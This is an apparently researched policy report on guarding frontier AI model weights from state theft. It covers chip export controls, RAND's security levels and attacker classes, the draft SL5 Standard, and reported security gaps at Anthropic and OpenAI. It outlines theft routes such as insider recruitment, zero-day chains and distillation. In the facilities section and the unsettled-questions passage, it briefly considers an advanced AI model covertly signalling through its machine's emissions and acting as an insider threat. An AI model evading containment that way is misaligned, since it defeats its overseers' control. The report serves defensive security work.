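# Protecting U.S. frontier AI models from theft: counterintelligence and model security as alternatives to export controls

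## Protecting models and denying access: the background

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier labs. U.S. officials regard the country's lead in these models as a military and economic asset, and they have two broad ways to keep it. The first is denial, in which the government stops rivals from getting the means to build comparable models, above all advanced chips. It does this mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send a product or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The second is protection, in which the labs and the government guard the labs' existing models and secrets against theft by foreign states. Both policies are aimed mainly at China.

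### What a foreign state would want

Training a model produces a long list of numbers called the model weights. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI system". Anyone who has the file containing the weights and suitable computers can run the model without having paid for the training. A thief can also train the safeguards out of it, which the lab's paying customers cannot do. Labs now replace their best models several times a year, so a stolen one falls behind the frontier within months. It still works, though, and a model that could find security holes in banking software when it was stolen can still look for them months later.

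Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about building and training models, such as which mixtures of data work, how to keep thousands of chips running together for weeks, and which promising ideas failed. Some of this know-how is recorded in code and documents, and the rest is in people's heads. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result is worth about as much to a rival as doubling its stock of chips, and it will probably help with the next model too. A training trick loses its value once another lab publishes it, but experience of running very large training jobs may stay useful for years.

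Labs also hold finished or nearly finished models that they have not released. These are also weights, but they are worth extra until release because nobody outside the lab can use them yet. A foreign intelligence service that stole one would have it before the lab's own customers did and before anyone had prepared defences against it.

Research findings can lose their value fastest of all. Suppose a lab's model discovers a zero-day, a software flaw that the defender does not yet know about. A spy agency could use the flaw the same day, but the finding is worth very little once the software's maker has issued a fix and users have installed it.

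### Three routes of loss

A foreign state's hackers can break into a lab's network, or its agents can reach the machines themselves. They must then exfiltrate the stolen data, which means moving it out of the network or building.

An attacker can use an insider, someone with authorised access who steals by choice or under pressure. Winter-Levy gives the example of Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information.

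It can also copy a model without taking its files, by sending the released model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation.

The routes yield different things. Querying a model lets an attacker imitate it but never yields its weights, and it works only on models that outsiders can access. An insider may be the best source of algorithmic secrets, since a good engineer can remember some of them without copying a file. Breaking in suits the theft of weights. RAND, an American research institute, grades labs on a five-level scale by how strong an attacker they could stop from stealing their weights.

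Choosing where to put a lab's computers is a security decision as well as a commercial one. Winter-Levy describes the worry that a government with an American data centre on its soil would have physical access to the machines, which would make it easier to steal weights, training data and algorithmic insights. In an extreme case, the government could seize the building.

### How the chip controls work

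Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the best ones. U.S. export controls rely on this need for American-designed chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and administers most U.S. export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It also restricted certain activities by Americans that support China's chip industry. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier models. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with U.S. technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

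The bureau rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so their TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Above certain scores, an exporter needs a licence for China, and approval depends on which review policy applies. Officials refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" unless there is a strong reason to agree, and weigh each one individually under "case-by-case review".

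In January 2026 the government moved from the first policy to the second for the H200 and its equivalents, a change President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The law firm Covington noted in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that foreign-made chips would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for testing. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department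 of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Under the reopening, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Despite the approvals, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in its latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The company's interim chief executive disclosed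 the halt on 17 November, which put the future of the licensing arrangement in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

That same week the government tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that many lawmakers considered this a loophole. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries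 under U.S. arms embargoes. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted to China from those countries than from most others.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100 or H200 chips, close to the TechCrunch estimate of 750 cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The bureau had approved more than a thousand times that number for direct sale to China within six months. Any comparison between protection and denial has to start from the fact that denial in late 2026 is a set of partial restrictions, some loosening while others tighten.

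How much even the strictest denial of access achieves is disputed. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Its main evidence is the spread of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a large public library of models. The download share is good evidence that the models are popular but weaker evidence about the frontier, because a chip shortage could hold back a country's best model without making its smaller ones much less popular.

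### Exports that never leave the country

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Showing someone source code or a design document can count as a release, as can explaining a process aloud. If a chip company in California hires an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it may need a licence before the engineer opens controlled design documents, much as it would before emailing them to Shanghai. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee status or asylum. It also does not cover published information or research that its authors are free to publish.

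The rule applies export controls inside the lab, where they begin to resemble protection. But it applies only to technology that the regulations cover, and their treatment of AI models has changed. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster noted.

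Even where it applies, the deemed-export rule sorts people by citizenship and immigration status, so identifying spies requires other methods. The rule doesn't restrict an American citizen whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, and a licence for a foreign engineer doesn't show that the engineer is loyal.

### Why each can fail without the other

Denying access limits what a rival can buy or rent, while protecting models limits what it can steal. The two depend on each other, as an example with invented round numbers shows.

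Suppose that training a certain frontier model takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. A rival with only 5,000 chips of the same kind would need 1,800 days, almost five years, and the model would be obsolete by then, so chip controls would have worked. But if the rival's hackers steal the finished weights, the controls don't keep it from having the model. If one copy runs on eight chips, the rival can run 625 copies at once, starting as soon as its engineers have the software ready.

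Export controls still limit how many copies of a stolen model the thief can run. The lab could run 12,500 copies on its 100,000 chips, twenty times the thief's 625. This shortage matters for tasks that need vast numbers of copies, such as serving a whole economy or running research on a huge scale, but 625 copies may be enough to find flaws in an enemy's power grid.

Stealing a secret method helps a rival more slowly than stealing a model. If the method halves the computation required, the rival needs 900 days instead of 1,800. That is still too slow, but the theft helps the rival as much as smuggling 5,000 chips would, and customs inspections could not have stopped it.

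In the reverse case, the labs have perfect security, so nothing leaks and nobody can copy a model by querying it. The rival can still train a comparable model of its own in about three months if it can buy or rent 100,000 chips and its engineers are good enough to work out what the labs have kept secret.

The two policies also affect each other directly. The bureau's justification for the November rule lists "algorithmic theft" and cyber-espionage among the ways a rival could use advanced AI, so selling chips may help the buyer steal. Every stolen model also makes the buyer's existing chips more useful. Some people in the policy debate nonetheless want protection to replace export controls, while others think it can only accompany them.

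### Who does counterintelligence

Counterintelligence is work to detect, prevent and disrupt spying by foreign states. It overlaps with computer security but starts by identifying which intelligence service is after a company's secrets, which people it is using to get them, and what it already has. Three U.S. bodies matter most for protecting AI models.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads counterintelligence inside the United States, investigates economic espionage and can arrest suspects. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, which can reveal operations the victims have not noticed, and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates counterintelligence strategy across the government and warns companies about foreign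 spying. Frontier labs run their own security, with company staff rather than these agencies doing the daily work.

Denying China access to chips also requires counterintelligence. Tang reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. U.S. officials also suspect that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a Politico report that Inquisitr relayed. If they are right, Chinese intelligence had someone inside the chip supply chain that export controls are meant to regulate.

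## RAND's five security levels and what the top level requires

The five-level scale for grading labs' security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. People who work on AI security still use its terms. A lab "at SL3" could probably keep its weights from a well-funded criminal gang, but not necessarily from a foreign intelligence service.

The scale measures only how well the weights are protected. RAND chose weights partly because they are valuable to a thief and partly because they are easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a very large file, and most work on a model doesn't require reading that file directly. Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate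 RAND scale for them.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes roughly the largest operation that fits in each. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | Typical attackers | Staff | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
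| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

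Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but can already reach systems that the syndicate would spend months trying to enter. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

States can do more than the budgets alone would allow, because an intelligence agency has legal cover, can intercept communications, and reuses tools it has already paid for. In RAND's example, a way of running code through someone's Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already owns one can reuse it for very little.

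OC4 and OC5 operations differ largely in how much priority a state gives them. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few they care about most. The same agency could therefore be an OC4 attacker to one lab and an OC5 attacker to another. A lab that can withstand routine Chinese espionage may still lose its weights if Beijing makes stealing them a top priority, as it might well do for a model that could automate AI research.

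### How RAND rated the attacks

RAND (2024) listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that checks those credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are access to data through eavesdropping, stray electronic signals or supposedly isolated networks; physical entry, including armed break-ins and military takeover; compromising suppliers; and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

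RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and six were government specialists in information security. RAND included an attack method if it found evidence of a real attack, if most experts who commented thought the method was emerging and likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that remain secret.

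The experts also helped RAND score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (a chance of at most 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Each score assumes one attempt against an average technology company with basic, SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the method is meant to defeat. An attempt counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, but a complete theft may take several methods in a row. A score of 5 for a state therefore doesn't mean that it has a more than 80 percent chance of stealing a well-defended model.

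Human intelligence shows how the ratings work.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and other willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Amateurs and lone professionals have little chance of corrupting an employee. A crime syndicate is about as good at bribery and extortion as a state agency on a standard operation, but it probably can't get its own candidate hired. The agency can do so about half the time. If the state makes the operation a top priority, every method in the group probably works.

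A determined agency can also try more than once. Suppose it tries to place an agent at each of three labs, with a 50 percent chance of success each time, the middle of the range for a score of 3. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent.

Much weaker attackers can exploit software flaws. Amateurs score 3 for exploiting flaws that a company has not patched. For finding and using a single zero-day, the five scores are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and the lower ones are probably out of date. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described how someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux, which most servers run. Models have improved a great deal since then, which helps small attackers most because the big agencies were already good at finding zero-days.

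The scores are informed judgements rather than measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND settled on a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating averages. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3, but much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for protecting models from China. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If this is true, judging states by their known attacks will underestimate them, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

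Eight attack methods, including getting an agent hired and slipping past physical access controls, score 1 for the first three classes of attacker and higher for OC4. A company that worries mainly about criminals has little commercial reason to defend against these methods, and RAND suspected that many companies had not considered them.

### What each level adds

A security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. For each level, RAND set a benchmark listing the minimum measures it thought a system would need. Each benchmark includes all the measures in the lower ones.

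A lab can meet SL1 with ordinary good practice. It uses a reputable cloud provider, requires two-factor authentication at login, encrypts the weights where it can and logs who has opened them.

At SL2 the lab applies the best standard practices to all its systems, because an attacker needs only one neglected system. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, and pays outsiders to test its defences. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, though neither set is meant to stop an insider.

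SL3 adds protection against insiders. The lab moves its weights to dedicated, centrally controlled machines and cuts the number of people who can reach them. Those who keep access use the model through a restricted interface that makes the weights hard to copy, and some actions need more than one person's approval. An insider-threat programme watches for employees who may be stealing or under pressure. Some of RAND's experts insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases this conflict by letting researchers keep working with a model whose weights they cannot easily copy.

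From SL4 upwards, the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. It isolates the machines that store the weights and limits how fast data can leave them. It also adopts confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. The lab bans personal devices near the equipment, vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. The experts argued heatedly about the limit on outgoing data. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and seriously harm legitimate users.

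SL5 requires the weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. Nobody may enter the room unsupervised, and even authorised staff cannot take large amounts of data out of it. Hardware and software must come from the lab itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Overall protection should match what the U.S. government requires for its most closely held secrets.

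RAND also wants more independent layers of security as the levels rise, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped an attacker half the time, for example, two layers would let through one attempt in four, four would let through one in 16, and eight would let through one in 256. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who controls several layers, or a flaw in a component they share, could let an attacker through all of them at once.

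In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security agencies.

### Confidential computing and isolation

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and anyone who fully controls the server can then normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a protected part of the hardware that even the server's administrators cannot read. Before receiving the decryption key, the hardware sends a signed proof of its identity and of the software it is running, which is called attestation. If an attacker has changed the software, the proof fails and the hardware does not receive the key.

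RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It was still a goal two years later. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI and security, who ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth.

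Current AI chips provide part of the protection needed. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor rather than the AI chip (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). Commercial designs are also not guaranteed to withstand an attacker who can physically handle the chip. That risk is acceptable for a bank renting servers, but a state trying to steal a frontier model may well have someone inside the building.

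An air gap, meaning the absence of any outside network connection, removes the route most hackers use. Staff still have to carry data and software updates in and results out, and an attacker can try to use those transfers to get across. RAND gave attacks on air-gapped networks a score of 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, meaning that a standard state operation would cross the gap in 20 to 40 percent of attempts and a top-priority one in 60 to 80 percent. If an intruder does reach the weights, the limit on outgoing data, if low enough, prevents them from copying several terabytes before the weights lose much of their value.

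### The draft SL5 Standard

RAND's benchmark lists measures without telling a lab how to build or buy them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as version 0.1 in March 2026, begins to fill in the requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart helps lead, produced it. The group's technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs and specialists from government. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though neither necessarily endorses the result.

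Version 0.1 of the draft covers only what a lab must begin years ahead, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. It builds on the U.S. government's standard catalogue of security controls but omits many controls that SL5 would also require.

Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect more than RAND's benchmarks do, including research code and the data going into and out of models. They mainly have in mind a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, so that using the best model internally is worth more than selling access to it. A strictly isolated network cannot serve ordinary customers, but under this assumption the lab can more easily afford to lose that revenue.

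**Networks.** The SL5 network may link several buildings by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas that hold the most sensitive weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and no network line may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that answers and results get through but stealing the weights would be impractically slow. Larger transfers have to leave on encrypted drives.

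The top level would change researchers' daily work. They could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because someone would have to test and digitally sign each program first. They would have more freedom outside the enclaves, where models could also run their own research experiments in confined environments. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, or might require carrying drives between buildings once a day.

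The top level requires AI chips that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to each other, resist tampering and refuse to run unsigned code. The chips must also prevent an attacker from combining many permitted operations into one that leaks the weights, which current chips cannot do. Designers need to add such features before a chip goes into production, so a lab that wants them in 2029 must ask for them before 2028.

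**Facilities.** RAND adapts the U.S. rules for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no wireless equipment and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a spy could analyse, so the racks holding the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, enough to cut a signal's power to one ten-billionth. The shielding also guards against the possibility that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own machine's emissions.

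**Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All employees complete a disclosure form that resembles the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and investigators interview employees in the two highest levels, along with their references. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the highest level accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

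**Supply chain.** The lab keeps an inventory of its suppliers, uses more than one where it can, and inspects important components for tampering. It also holds outside training data, code and other material in a separate staging area, where software checks for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model and people review doubtful cases. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

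They also acknowledge limits to staff vetting and have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. A private company can use only sources legally open to it, so it can miss something about an applicant that an intelligence agency already knows. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict employee monitoring. They think labs may need classified contracts, government information or new legislation.

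Some engineering questions are also unsettled: whether encrypted lines between distant buildings can withstand attack by a leading state at all, how low the limit on outgoing data should be, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings but leaves open how much that assurance is worth compared with government accreditation. It also counts a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific defences against it to later versions.

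### Cost, lost productivity and time

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme and puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. The figure has no breakdown, and not all of it would be the added cost of SL5, since large AI data centres are very expensive even with ordinary security. Nevo wants the government to own the facilities and private partners to help run them, much as at the national laboratories. A feasibility study and small pilot sites would come first, and the pilots would run finished models but not train new ones.

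Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't pay for this themselves. They bear only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages a model, and a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Gekker and colleagues take a similar view and call for public investment in protections that a single company cannot justify commercially.

A lab considering SL5 has a rough idea of the building costs but almost no idea of how much research it would give up. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that strict government-style compartments, in which people know only what their own task requires, would be "prohibitive" for AI research, but gave no estimate of the loss. Government clearances take too long for companies that hire quickly, and many of the labs' technical staff are not U.S. citizens. Engineers also don't want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. RAND's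 experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research and change how people work together.

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 have stayed at a few years. Nevo proposed a sprint of two to three years. In May 2025 Thiergart said that the work had to happen within one to two years and that the field was probably already about three years late. The task force now aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that any lab that decides to adopt it then can do so within six months.

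RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could make SL5 facilities today with proven technology if the facilities only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is progress on the 2024 verdict, but it leaves out training, where researchers constantly change code and most need access to the weights.

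Delaying security work raises its cost because companies are already building data centres on a huge scale. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. It describes plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres that are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. Builders also lack suitable security standards. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training, and an official analysis of the gaps, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), was still a draft in July.

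### Whether anything in daily use can stop a top state priority

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Attackers have already breached U.S. intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A lab's staff also have to bring in code and data, repair machines and take out results, and an agency with a thousand specialists can spend years looking for a weakness in one of these routines. It may also know methods of attack that the defenders have never heard of. Other experts thought that the measures in SL3 would be enough against any attacker. Given such wide disagreement, nobody outside the intelligence agencies should be very confident about what would happen.

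Supporters of SL5 can reply that a few successful thefts would be consistent with its definition. RAND defines the four lower levels as protection that can "likely" thwart the corresponding attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues use similar wording for SL5.

The weaker definition is more realistic, but it is hard to test. A lab that has seen no theft may have stopped every attempt or failed to notice one that succeeded. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. These would expose weaknesses that commercial testers can't find, and a lab that failed one would know it wasn't at SL5. A pass would be weaker evidence, because a quarterly exercise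 can't reproduce an operation that lasts for years.

Imperfect protection is still worth having. States can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so a lab that forces an attacker to use one greatly increases the resources the theft requires. Delaying a theft also helps, because model weights become outdated quickly.

The objection is strongest for models that labs sell to the public. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The SL5 Standard avoids the problem by cutting the connection, which a lab cannot do to a model that customers use over the internet. A lab could keep its most capable model for internal research and sell a weaker one, but it would lose revenue and competitors could offer something better. For now, SL5 is more realistic for models that labs keep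 to themselves, or that run for the government on fixed software in special facilities.

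## How well Anthropic and OpenAI are protected in 2026

Security reviews found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the levels RAND designed to stop attacks by states, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

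### The reviews and their limits

RAND wrote the scale the reviewers used, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes. Anthropic says that RAND also made the assessments, and objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This is a real flaw in the assessments. Outsiders can read a lab's published reports, interview former employees and probe its internet-facing systems, but they can't count the employees who can open the weights or check whether the limit on outgoing data works. They could also miss a weakness as easily as a strength, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too harsh.

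The rating is also fairly coarse, because a lab can be "just below" SL3 with one serious gap or several.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied Anthropic's and OpenAI's security practices, told the Financial Times that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below the level needed to defend against China. Rosen said that to improve, they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These changes could slow the development of new models. Rosen also thinks the labs would benefit from seeing the government's classified assessments of the threat.

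Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the labs' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. She told the newspaper that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". RAND thanked her for contributing to its 2024 report, so she helped with the scale and her opinion is not an entirely independent check on the result.

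Whether Anthropic meets SL3 or falls slightly short of it makes little difference to the argument about China, because even a lab that fully met SL3 would have no assurance of stopping a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. SL4 is the level meant to stop such operations.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its released models and one it calls only "Model 2", and an appendix deals with the security of model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, summarises the appendix. The company's current protections are called ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own scale that is different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed them to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states using novel chains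 of zero-days, as out of scope.

Each flaw in such a chain gets the attacker to the next. The first might let them into an engineer's laptop, the second give them control of the whole machine, and the third open a path to the servers. Calling such attacks out of scope means that Anthropic doesn't claim it could stop them, though it may still try.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may help explain the rating. The main thing SL3 adds to SL2 is protection against insiders, and a lab that plans only for unsophisticated insiders has probably not done everything on RAND's list.

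Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can stop the attackers it leaves out. This is an informed guess, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, but it matches what the reviewers reportedly found at OpenAI.

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described them as measures against non-state attackers. Their scope was the same in August 2026, although Anthropic's models had become far better at hacking and therefore far more useful to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to reach a higher standard.

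The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network, and two people must approve any access to the weights. Its machines run only software on an approved list. Staff log in with physical security keys from authorised devices, and those with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The company restricts where it stores files in the cloud, divides its network into segments, rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations and monitors everything centrally for unusual activity.

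Some of this goes beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, points out that the approved-software list is an SL4 measure. The limit on outgoing data is a step towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces it in the network and RAND's benchmark calls for hardware. OpenAI may be doing similar things but has published less about them. Outsiders know what Anthropic's controls are but can't tell how well they work, because the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six. That is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief.

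Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding computers from different providers, some of which have weaker security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Labs are also checking customers more carefully and making it harder to distil a model, or copy its abilities by training on its answers. As these and other ways of getting a model's abilities become more difficult, states have more reason to steal its weights.

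### What the companies have promised

Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which sets out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These frameworks include security commitments, which vary considerably in how strong an attacker they are meant to stop.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that the whole industry get to where the theft of a model's weights would not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders had a high level of access. That would require much stronger protection than Anthropic says it has now.

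OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI accepts that a model needs extra security during development if it has reached Critical or is expected to, even if OpenAI never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception, since few such frameworks include specifics about models that stay inside the company. But according to the essay, the details of the extra security, including the timetable, are vague or missing. A model that never went through the relevant tests might also never trigger the rule.

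Google DeepMind comes closest to naming a standard that someone could check. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4, which protects only against a state's routine operations, for models that could fully automate that research.

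In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous class of models against hacking and theft, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. In August 2025, xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing its models, which is roughly Anthropic's current standard.

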